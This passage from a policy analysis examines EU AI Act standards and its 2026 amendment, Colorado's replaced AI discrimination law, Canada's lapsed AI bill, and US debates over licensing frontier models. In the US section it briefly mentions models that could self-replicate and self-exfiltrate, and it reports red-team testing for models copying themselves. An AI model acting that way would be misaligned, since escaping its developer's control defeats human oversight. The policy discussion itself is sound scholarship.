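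Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that by April 2025 work on the standards was behind schedule and likely to finish in 2026. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional shortcut that let a draft skip the final vote if it did well in its public enquiry, with the committee dealing with any comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Critics of a standard might therefore get an answer only after companies had started to rely on it.

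The first standard appeared in July 2026. It is a quality management standard, covering how a company organises, documents and checks its work (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). It should help vendors show that they work carefully, but it is unlikely to specify how large a gap they may leave between older and younger applicants.

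### The 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026, before most of the standards existed. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying them, with a timetable that depended on when standards and other support became available. In the final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and late national authorities.

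The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and policing. They apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Each month of delay adds to the number of systems that may never have to comply. A high-risk system that a company puts on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. A single unit on the market before that date exempts every later copy of the same type and model, so a vendor that launches its recruitment software in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged without complying. Systems meant for public authorities are a partial exception, because their providers and users must comply by August 2030.

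The amendment also tied the high-risk tier more closely to injury by narrowing which AI in regulated products can fall into it. Such AI can be high-risk if it is a "safety component". Legislators clarified that this term excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Machinery moved out of the AI Act's main scheme. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. By August 2027 it must also specify where other product laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that it can limit duplicate duties under the Act. Legislators allowed this only if overall protection does not fall. The effect will depend largely on how the Commission compares two sets of rules when the standards for one of them are unfinished.

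Companies and users of AI outside the high-risk tier may now process sensitive personal data, such as data on race, where strictly necessary to find and correct serious bias. This eases the conflict between privacy and fairness but doesn't require anyone outside the tier to look for bias. Legislators also weakened the duty to train staff in AI and added a ban on "nudification" apps.

The 2026 Omnibus amendments kept the core of the AI Act, including the four risk tiers, the Annex III list of high-risk uses, and the systemic-risk class with its threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute. The requirements for high-risk systems changed mainly in detail, such as a simpler documentation form for smaller companies. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) advises companies that the extra time to comply does not materially reduce the work.

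### The liability rules that did not follow

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second stage for people whom the tiers failed to protect. Its AI Liability Directive was meant to help victims win compensation in national courts. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about their systems (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*, 2025). If a company had broken certain duties under the AI Act, a court could also have presumed that the breach caused the harm.

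The directive's problem definition was better than that of many AI laws. It identified the victims and explained that AI's complexity made it hard for them to prove who was at fault. The directive's main measures addressed that difficulty. But the Commission had no statistics on damage, because most of the products concerned were not yet on the market.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) criticises how the Commission compared its options. The board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments and had also criticised the AI Act's in 2020, found that the third option contained the same measures as the first, plus a promise to review them later. It told officials to present "genuine and credible alternatives". It also found that they had not discussed the European Parliament's idea of fully reversing the burden of proof,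 which would have made companies prove they were not liable. The draft estimated that the AI market would gain between €500 million and €1.1 billion, but the study behind the estimate had not modelled the draft's options.

National governments were then indifferent to the proposal. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes doubts about whether it was needed, since the EU was revising its general product liability law to cover software. The Commission sent an updated version in July 2024 to match the finished AI Act, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025) reported that the Commission's reason was "no foreseeable agreement", at a time when technology companies were pressing for simpler rules.

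The announcement came soon after the US vice president, JD Vance, attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have played a part, but that the proposal's prospects had already seemed poor before the summit. The formal withdrawal followed in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* file.

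The AI Act laid some of the groundwork for the directive, as policy sequencing would predict, by requiring companies to keep records that victims could have used in court. But it did nothing to make governments want the directive. They also had a partial substitute in the new product liability law, which covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not discrimination, so it would not help the bookkeeper rejected by biased software. Even if governments had adopted the directive, its presumption would have been of little use against makers of high-risk systems until those makers' duties started to apply.

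### Which of the five outcomes occurred

The five outcomes from climate policy fit most of these changes, but not the withdrawn directive, which never became law.

| Change | Outcome | Evidence of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers and the list of high-risk uses | Kept | Possible, but needs proof that a better option failed because of the cost of switching |
| Separate rules for general-purpose models | Layered upon | Weak, since legislators chose to keep the tiers and do not seem to have been trying to work around them |
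| Threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Kept | Weak, since the Commission can change it without a new law |
| High-risk duties moved to 2027 and 2028 | Postponed | Not yet, after a single delay |
| Narrower "safety component" | Kept, with a smaller scope | None |
| AI requirements for machinery | Kept, but moved to another law | None, though the type of duty survived |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | Layered upon | None |

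The EU did not replace any instrument. The systemic-risk class comes closest to putting an old instrument to a new purpose, because it applies the familiar risk-management duty to dangers such as engineered pandemics. But the original tiers kept their purposes, so layering describes the change better.

### Why the tiers survived

The tiers may have survived because they work well enough. According to the amendment's preamble, companies and others asked for help and clarification, which suggests that many could accept the basic scheme. But legislators cannot have learned from experience that the high-risk tier works, because its main duties had never applied. Its survival in 2026 is evidence that people accepted the design, but very little evidence of whether it prevents harm.

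The political difficulty of changing the tiers is a more convincing explanation. The EU separated the AI amendment from a larger package and rushed it through so that the new dates would take effect before the old ones. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. If legislators had also reconsidered which uses belonged in the high-risk tier, every industry and campaign group interested in the list could have demanded changes. Legislators would probably have missed the deadline, and companies would have faced duties without standards. This explains why legislators did not redesign the tiers in 2026, but not why they kept them in 2023, when the whole text was still under negotiation.

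Lock-in overlaps with this explanation, but it also requires that another instrument would now prevent the harm better and that the existing one has defenders. There are some signs of such defenders. Standards committees have spent years working on the requirements of the high-risk tier, and companies have spent money preparing for them. Even BusinessEurope defended the logic of the tiers when it served to keep general-purpose models out. But none of this shows that a better alternative reached the negotiations and failed because of those defenders. The withdrawal of the liability directive does not show this either, because the directive would have supplemented the tiers and its opponents had other reasons to reject it.

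The evidence therefore favours political cost. Lock-in remains possible, but nobody has yet demonstrated it. The next test will come in 2027. Legislators have told the Commission to have the standards and guidance ready in time to avoid another delay. If the standards and guidance are late again and the EU postpones the dates again, it will start to look as though legislators can neither apply the high-risk tier nor abandon it.

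## Risk-tier legislation that never took effect in Colorado and Canada

When the standards for high-risk AI ran late, the EU postponed the duties on those systems but kept its risk tiers. Colorado and Canada also drafted legislation that put heavier duties on a riskier class of AI systems, but neither took effect. Colorado's legislature passed its law in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, weeks before it was due to start. Canada's bill died in Parliament in January 2025.

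### How the 2024 Colorado law worked

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) mainly covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or are a substantial factor in one. Decisions could be consequential in eight fields: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI system that chose whom a company interviewed would be high-risk, but one that managed its stock would not. For other systems, the main duty was to tell people they were dealing with AI if this was not obvious.

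Legislators defined the harm, "algorithmic discrimination", as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from using an AI system and disfavours people because of a protected characteristic, such as age, disability, race or sex. Because the definition included "impact", a company could discriminate without intending to.

Developers (companies that make the systems) and deployers (companies that use them) both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of this discrimination. Developers also had to give deployers documents about training data and tests for bias. Deployers had four further duties:

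- run a risk management programme for discrimination
- complete a company impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change to the system
- tell people about the system before it affected a decision and, after an unfavourable one, give reasons, a chance to correct their data and a way to appeal
- report any discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general within 90 days

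Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees did not have to run the programme or complete the assessments. Only the attorney general could enforce the law. If a company had met all the law's requirements, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

The risk management programme had to be reasonable in light of a recognised framework, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's, so legislators were using a general framework to address one particular harm.

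### Whether the instrument came first

Colorado's bill began as a template for many states. In 2023 Connecticut state senator James Maroney formed a bipartisan group of state legislators to write AI laws because Congress had not acted. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* says that the group had about 30 lawmakers and that the Future of Privacy Forum, a research organisation, convened it. Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of Colorado's Senate, introduced his version in April 2024, about a month before the session ended. Within two weeks he had rewritten much of it to follow changes in Connecticut, according to *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill* (2024) in The Sum & Substance, a news site run by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce.

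Rodriguez told a Senate committee that he wanted to "build a chassis for common-sense base regulations", and that the base of the bill was "accountability, assessments and disclosures". All three are regulatory instruments, and his comparison to a chassis suggests that they could be applied to different harms.

Senate Bill 24-205 as introduced also covered far more than discrimination. It would have required developers of general-purpose AI models to have a copyright policy and a summary of their training content, and developers of image or text generators to mark their output as synthetic. Some of these requirements closely followed the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved a month earlier. For example, both texts required the marking technology to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable.

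But the introduced bill also opened its definitions with algorithmic discrimination, and its main duty was to take reasonable care against it. There was already substantial evidence of that harm. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Rodriguez's Bill to Establish Standards for Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentioned biased decisions in hiring, housing, finance and health coverage.

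The amendments removed most provisions unrelated to discrimination, including the duties on general-purpose models and synthetic content. They also changed the definition of the harm. The introduced version counted a system as discriminatory if it "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment, while the enacted version required its use to result in such treatment. On 3 May, Rodriguez told the Senate that "at the core of this bill is high-risk discrimination".

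The drafters had a harm in view from the start, so the record does not support calling the enacted law simply instrument-first. But they also had ready-made instruments, and they fitted several other problems to those instruments before amendments removed those problems. Evidence of whether and how the Connecticut group considered other instruments for addressing discrimination would settle more, because much of the choice took place there.

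The law does fairly well on the three-question test. Legislators named a harm, and the duty of care, the assessments and the reports all depended on it. But if they had instead worried about chatbots that encourage self-harm, they could have kept the risk programme and the yearly assessment and changed only a few words. Only the right to reasons and an appeal is clearly specific to a law about decisions.

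### Two years of attempted repairs

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024) lists 17 witnesses who testified before a House committee that May. One supported the bill, four opposed it, one was neutral, and eleven wanted amendments, though not the same ones. Business groups worried about the cost and the vague definitions. Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, objected that companies would report on themselves and that the presumption of reasonable care was too generous to them.

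The governor's technology office and the Chamber of Commerce both suggested a task force instead of a law. Rodriguez replied that the long wait before the law took effect would serve the same purpose. The choice to enact the instrument first and settle its details later was deliberate. *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (The Sum & Substance, 2024) reported that the House passed the bill 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7. By then Connecticut's governor had threatened to veto the matching bill, so Colorado went ahead alone.

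Governor Jared Polis signed SB24-205 on 17 May 2024 but told legislators that it would create a "complex compliance regime". He also objected that the law went beyond intentional discrimination, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024). A week later, a group of trade associations complained in AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024) that legislators had left the "overwhelming majority" of their concerns unaddressed.

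A task force then met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. Rodriguez chaired it, and its members included Forseth, the head of the Chamber of Commerce, and Margot Kaminski, the legal scholar who had criticised risk regulation for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted the proposed changes by how close the members were to agreeing. They were close on "relatively minor" points but firmly disagreed about how much influence an AI system must have on a decision before the law applies, and about whether to keep a duty of care. They thought any agreement on the definition of algorithmic discrimination would probably depend on what companies had to do about it.

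The parties reversed the textbook order by refusing to settle the definition until they knew the duties. A broad definition is a much heavier burden on a company that has to prevent every instance of the harm than on one that only has to publish a notice. People with something at stake will probably often bargain over the definition and the duties together.

Attempts to amend the law failed in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that Polis called partly for this purpose. The special session only delayed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

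### What the 2026 law changed

Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May 2026 and passed it on 12 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the 2024 provisions and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

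| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI system is a substantial factor in a consequential decision, which means that it assists in the decision and could change the outcome | An automated tool that processes personal data materially influences a consequential decision, which means that its output does affect the outcome |
| Named harm | Algorithmic discrimination | An "adverse outcome": a refusal, or materially worse terms, whether fair or unfair |
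| Developers' duties | Reasonable care, documents for deployers, a public statement, reports to the attorney general | Documents for deployers, notice of important updates |
| Deployers' duties | Reasonable care, a risk programme, yearly assessments, notices and reasons, reports to the attorney general | A notice beforehand, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome, records kept for three years |
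| Individual rights | Correction of data; appeal, with human review where technically feasible | Correction of data; human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only, with a defence for companies that find and fix a breach and follow a recognised framework | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the breach (until 2030) |

The duties meant to find discrimination are gone, but the 2026 law has some advantages for the 58-year-old bookkeeper whom biased software rejected. The employer must explain what part the software played. If the bookkeeper asks and it is commercially reasonable, a trained person with power to change the decision must review the application. The right to correct data does not help, because the data were accurate and the law excludes the software's scores and predictions from correction.

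The other applicants are worse off. In the earlier example, the software rejected 820 of 1,000 older applicants, 120 of whom would have passed a fair tool. If one in ten of those rejected asks for a review, and the reviewers make no mistakes, about 12 of the 120 get their chance back and 108 do not. The 2024 law would have required the employer to check every year for a gap between younger and older applicants and report it. The 2026 law doesn't require anyone to check. An annual check might have missed the gap or measured it badly, but a system of individual complaints is unlikely to reveal it.

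Colorado's 2026 law still addresses discrimination. It sets out how courts should divide fault between a developer and a deployer when somebody sues under the state's existing discrimination laws, and it voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. These provisions may make it easier for people to work out whom to sue, but they don't help people discover that they were discriminated against.

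The list of consequential decisions changed least. The 2024 bill listed ten fields when introduced and eight when enacted, and the 2026 law lists seven. The 2026 law dropped legal services and replaced housing with the lease or purchase of a home in Colorado. The other fields are much the same, and they still determine who must comply. The list suits both laws because unfair discrimination and unexplained refusals do the most damage in the same parts of life.

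The replacement does surprisingly well on the three-question test. Its main duties apply when a person suffers an adverse outcome, and they would do nothing about faked election videos or dangerous models. Its weakness is how it defines the problem. A bank produces an adverse outcome when it refuses a loan to someone who plainly cannot repay it, and also when its software marks down applicants by race. Legislators identified who might suffer, but they no longer distinguished people a company has wronged from people it has merely turned down.

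### Federal pressure on state laws

In 2025, while Colorado was arguing over its AI law, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Polis publicly supported the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), while 40 attorneys general, including Colorado's Phil Weiser, opposed it. EPIC is a privacy campaign group that regretted the loss of the 2024 safeguards.

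In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's law in particular and set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over the 2024 law, arguing that it violated the company's right to free speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, 2026). The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) calls this the first time the federal government had joined a lawsuit against a state AI law.

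The Justice Department (2026) made two equal protection claims. The first was that companies cannot prevent unintended differences between groups without taking race and sex into account, which would itself be discrimination. The second was that the law permitted discrimination the government approved of by exempting systems whose sole purpose was to widen an applicant pool for the sake of diversity.

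The claim about unintended differences depends on the remedy a company chooses. Setting a lower pass mark for one race treats people differently by race, but replacing a misleading measure, as researchers recommended for the health program that overlooked sick Black patients, arguably just makes the tool more accurate. The 2024 law required reasonable care without specifying a remedy, so a court might have upheld it for some remedies and not others. The legislature replaced the law before any court decided the question.

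Weiser had already agreed with xAI to temporarily not enforce the law, and the court made this an order. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the order barred enforcement for breaches that occurred up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's expected request for an injunction, and it covered any replacement that the legislature enacted in that session. The legislature was therefore replacing a law that the state could not then enforce, and the order could also delay enforcement of the new one.

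### Which explanation fits Colorado

Polis asked for changes to the law on the day he signed it, almost two years before the lawsuit, and legislators tried to change it twice in 2025, so federal pressure cannot explain why Colorado wanted to change it. The lawsuit may help explain why they succeeded in 2026, with a bill that took eleven days. The replacement dropped the duties that the Justice Department had attacked, and EPIC expected this to make some or all of the claims moot. But industry groups had wanted to remove the same duties since 2024, so the bill's contents do not show whose pressure mattered more.

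Industry opposition was constant, so it cannot by itself explain why reform failed in 2025 and succeeded in 2026. The other side changed its position. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists 23 witnesses at a Senate committee hearing on 5 May. Twelve supported the replacement, ten wanted amendments, one was neutral, and nobody opposed it. The supporters included the Colorado Technology Association and the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, which had each asked for amendments in 2024. The committee approved the bill by 5 votes to 0.

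Some of this came from a group that Polis had formed to negotiate a compromise. The rest probably came from the weak position of civil rights groups, which were defending a law that the attorney general could not enforce, the governor disliked and the federal government was attacking in court. A guaranteed notice and a human review may have looked better to them than a duty of care that might never apply. This is an inference from dates and testimony, and interviews with the negotiators could refute it.

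The disagreement about the harm also mattered. Polis and the Justice Department objected to a law that covered unintended discriminatory effects, which the law's defenders saw as the main danger of software. The legislature left this unresolved and wrote a law that applies to every adverse outcome, so nobody has to decide whether a particular outcome was discriminatory unless someone sues.

Legislators then had to act before the session ended, because the 2024 law would have taken effect on 30 June. They could have postponed it again, as they had the year before, so the deadline explains why they acted that May better than it explains what they chose.

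### Canada defined the harm and left the class empty

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, which mostly concerned privacy. The proposed act did not yet sort systems by their level of harm, although Coleman and her co-authors read it as doing so. It defined a "high-impact system" as one that met criteria in regulations, which the government had not written.

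By contrast, the bill fully defined harm, as physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss suffered by an individual. It dealt separately with "biased output", meaning output that treats people worse, without justification, on grounds that Canadian human rights law prohibits. Whoever was responsible for a high-impact system would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output, monitor whether the measures worked, publish a plain description of the system, and tell the minister if its use caused or was likely to cause material harm. A company that broke these rules could have faced a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater.

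The duties referred to harm, but nobody could tell which systems they covered. The definition of harm did not help, because it included economic loss to an individual, even money lost on a bad film recommendation. It was also narrow, since damage to an election or to a community's trust in its police is hard to describe as a loss to one person.

One offence in Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act did not depend on the undefined class of "high-impact" systems. It would have been a crime to make an AI system available, knowing that it was likely to cause serious injury or substantial property damage or being reckless about that risk, if the system then caused such harm. Because the offence was defined by the harm, a prosecutor could have used it against the maker of any AI system. The drafters could write a complete rule when they started with the harm.

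In a March 2023 companion document, the Canadian government said it would need about two years of consultation and drafting after the bill passed, so the law would apply no earlier than 2025. The document also suggested factors for deciding which systems were high-impact, such as the severity of the possible harm, how many people it might affect and whether they could opt out. These factors would have tied the high-impact class fairly closely to harm, but the bill did not include them.

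The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, supplied a list in proposed amendments that he sent to a House of Commons committee in October and November 2023. It had seven classes:

- employment decisions, such as hiring and promotion
- decisions about whether to provide a service to someone, and at what price
- the use of biometric data to identify people or judge their behaviour or state of mind
- the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms
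- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and tribunals
- policing

The amendments also added separate duties for general-purpose systems. A few months earlier, the government had offered companies a voluntary code for generative AI as a stopgap.

The list arrived 17 months after the bill and, much like the EU's Annex III and Colorado's consequential decisions, it listed uses. The committee had already started to hear witnesses, so some of them testified without knowing the bill's scope. Canada is a clearer case of instrument-first drafting than Colorado. Ministers had settled on risk assessment, record-keeping and fines for a special class of systems before they specified the systems, victims and causes they meant. Regulations are easier to amend than statutes, so a government that expects a technology to change has a reason to keep the details out of the statute. But the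 bill could have included the factors in the companion document without losing that flexibility.

### How the Canadian bill died

On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued. This ended the session, so every unfinished government bill died, including C-27. The committee had been going through the bill in order and had not finished the privacy provisions, so it never voted on the AI part.

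Timing is therefore the immediate cause, but much of the time was lost because the harm was unsettled. The government spent more than a year deciding which systems its class covered, and then the committee had to hear evidence on the answer. Attaching the AI rules to a disputed privacy reform took up more time. Industry was divided, with some companies asking for clearer or narrower rules, while many civil society groups wanted the government to withdraw the AI part and consult the public first. Unlike the Colorado law, the bill did not face a federal lawsuit.

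Later events suggest that timing alone does not explain the bill's failure. Trudeau's Liberal Party won the April 2025 election under Mark Carney and could have introduced the same bill again. Instead, Evan Solomon, the first minister for AI, said the government would focus less on warnings and regulation and more on helping the economy benefit from AI, and would not reintroduce the old Act in full. That autumn, he began consulting on a new national AI strategy.

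The measures that followed in 2025 were narrower. In December ministers introduced a criminal justice bill that would extend the offence of sharing intimate images without consent to sexual deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI. The harm, victim and offender are clear, and the rule doesn't need to define a class of high-impact systems. Ontario had meanwhile passed a law, in effect from January 2026, that requires many employers to disclose in job advertisements that they use AI to screen applicants. Canada's federal bill, which never took effect, would have required more of these employers.

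### Why a law is easier to replace before it applies

Canada offers no direct evidence about lock-in because its bill never became law, so no one had to reverse it. Colorado did have to reverse an early choice. Under the five outcomes, its 2024 law counts as replaced, with an old category surviving in the new law. That survival isn't lock-in. The parties disagreed about many things in the 2024 law, but there is no sign that a better trigger failed because the list of consequential decisions was too hard to give up.

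Colorado's 2024 act had barely begun to develop the features that make institutions hard to leave. Set-up costs were low because the act gave the attorney general's office no dedicated funding. Its replacement provides only $46,190 for the first year, to fund two fifths of one job. Companies had no experience of filing assessments, which might have given them a reason to keep the system. There was no coordination with other states, because Connecticut did not pass its matching bill in 2024 and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar one in 2025. Companies also had reason to expect the law to change, since Polis had said at the signing that it should, and this was a good reason not to spend much on complying.

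An instrument constituency, a group whose work depends on the instrument, had little time to form either. Judging by the organisations they represented, none of the 23 witnesses at the May 2026 hearing was there to defend impact assessments as a livelihood. The people the law was meant to help had no experience of it to defend, so a rejected applicant who had never received a statement of reasons would not notice when the legislature removed the right to one.

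A law that does not yet apply can still be hard to replace. The EU's high-risk duties did not yet apply when legislators kept them in 2026. The outcome differed from Colorado's partly because other parts of the AI Act were already in force, and any change needed the agreement of the Parliament and a large majority of 27 governments. Colorado needed the agreement of two chambers and a governor who had wanted changes from the start. The number of people who must agree to a change may matter as much as whether the law has taken effect.

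The two measures also differed in what would happen if legislators did nothing. Colorado's law would have taken effect on 30 June 2026, so its opponents had to win a vote to prevent that. Canada's bill needed its supporters to keep acting, and it died when the parliamentary session ended.

Replacing a law before it takes effect is easy, which can obscure the loss of evidence about how it would have worked. Rodriguez had argued that the wait before the law applied would serve as a task force, and it did produce meetings, reports and a compromise, but it could not produce evidence about discrimination. Legislators removed the yearly assessments without knowing whether they would have found any, and the 2026 law will not provide that information. Its only yearly report, from 2028 until the requirement expires in 2030, will count the attorney general's enforcement actions and the opportunities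 companies had to fix violations.

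## Voluntary commitments and licensing proposals for the most capable models

Colorado and Canada drafted their bills mainly for software that makes decisions about people, such as whom to hire. In 2023 a separate debate began in the United States over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Some senators and company executives wanted to require a licence, while the White House asked companies to accept a voluntary code, which the first companies did within two months. Congress has never enacted a licence requirement, though by late 2026 the head of a leading AI company was asking for something close to one.

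### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording of a voice clone reading a speech that ChatGPT had written for him, SecurityWeek reported. The speech complained of disinformation, deepening inequality and the exploitation of personal data (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

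Altman proposed a mixture of licensing and testing before release. He said he would create an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He was vaguer about the harm. Asked for his worst fear, he mostly avoided specifics, but he later said the agency should block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", which means copy themselves and escape from their developer's computers. That describes a hazard without specifying who would be hurt or how.

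The Associated Press (2023) reported that Marcus also wanted a regulator and compared it to the US Food and Drug Administration, while Altman cited the UN's nuclear agency. Both comparisons make the proposal look a little stronger than it was, because nobody in 2023 had a test for general-purpose models equivalent to those used for drugs or nuclear material. A drug company applies to sell a medicine for a particular illness and shows what happened to patients who took it, and nuclear inspectors look for a known material. Montgomery asked Congress to regulate AI "at the point of risk", with rules for specific uses.

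Four senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, warned that industries tend to capture the agencies that regulate them, and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue.

### A licence without a test

Four months later Hawley and Blumenthal jointly proposed a licence. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that they announced their framework on 8 September and that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year.

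The framework, which Senator Blumenthal's office published, covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. They would register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and reporting adverse incidents. The framework does not specify what the tests should look for, or what result would lead the body to refuse a licence.

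The two senators put most of the harms they named under liability rather than licensing, including breaches of privacy and civil rights, sexual deepfakes of real people, child sexual abuse material and interference in elections. Companies would answer for these harms in court or to the oversight body after they occurred. A developer could therefore meet every listed condition for a licence without showing that its model refuses to make sexual deepfakes. By the three-question test, the framework names harms, but the licence does not depend on them and would equally suit a senator concerned only with pandemics.

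*Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, endorsed licences for models like GPT-4 and urged lawmakers to write them into law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the government would first have to define the key elements of what it was licensing.

A licensing proposal can be tied more closely to a harm. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three other senators published a framework for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company would need a licence before release, and the evaluation would consider only whether the model had enough safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. The licence would not have addressed other harms, such as biased hiring. Congress did not enact this framework either.

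The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and barred developers of the largest models from releasing them unless they took part.

### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find flaws before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), and to develop ways of marking AI-generated images and audio.

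The White House list covered very different harms. Testers were to look for help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking ability, models that could copy themselves, and bias and discrimination. The commitments covered models more powerful than those already on the market, so companies promised very little about bias in their existing products. The companies said the commitments would last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

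In October 2023 President Biden turned part of the voluntary commitments into a legal duty. His executive order required companies to report their safety test results and security measures for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's rules for general-purpose models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California legislators had already used the same threshold in a bill, and New York legislators later did too.

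Canada's September 2023 code for advanced generative AI was organised around principles such as safety, fairness, transparency and human oversight. It mentioned malicious use, bias and wider effects on society, and asked companies to assess the foreseeable adverse effects of their systems. The government intended it as a stopgap until the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act took effect, but the act never passed.

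At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia each promised to publish a safety framework setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies would decide which risks were severe and where the thresholds lay. The Seoul commitments therefore hardly describe the harm that would trigger the promise to stop. They are less specific about harm than the White House list, which contains no such promise.

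### The arguments over a licence

Supporters of licensing point to irreversible harms. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. A company that has published a model's weights cannot recall them. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, damages could bankrupt the developer and still compensate hardly any of the victims. Of the main instruments, only a licence and a ban can keep a dangerous model off the market before anyone is hurt.

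Critics usually reply that this shows how bad the harm would be, but not how likely it is. Delay also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a drug that a blocked model might have helped to find. This objection is strong against a licence that officials can refuse on a general sense of danger, but weaker against one they can refuse only when a test finds that a model has a particular ability without matching safeguards.

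Doubts about feasibility start with that test, which Guha and colleagues warned an agency could not develop quickly. Events in 2026 have weakened this objection. The government restricted Anthropic's models and managed an OpenAI launch without any licensing statute, and executives at frontier companies considered this more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed, according to Politico reporting relayed in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). If officials are going to block models anyway, published criteria and a right of appeal are an improvement, even if the criteria are crude at first.

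Montgomery objected that a licence for models burdens harmless uses as well as dangerous ones, since the same model can write a poem or help plan an attack. Her alternative, rules for uses, works well for a bank or an employer, which regulators can find and which has a reputation to protect. A terrorist will not comply with such rules. They also don't cover unreleased models, which can still malfunction or be stolen.

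Others think the scope is too narrow, because smaller models can be dangerous too, especially those anyone can download and alter. Licensing the largest models does not remove that danger, but it can give a government some warning, since dangerous abilities will usually appear first in the largest models and reach smaller ones later.

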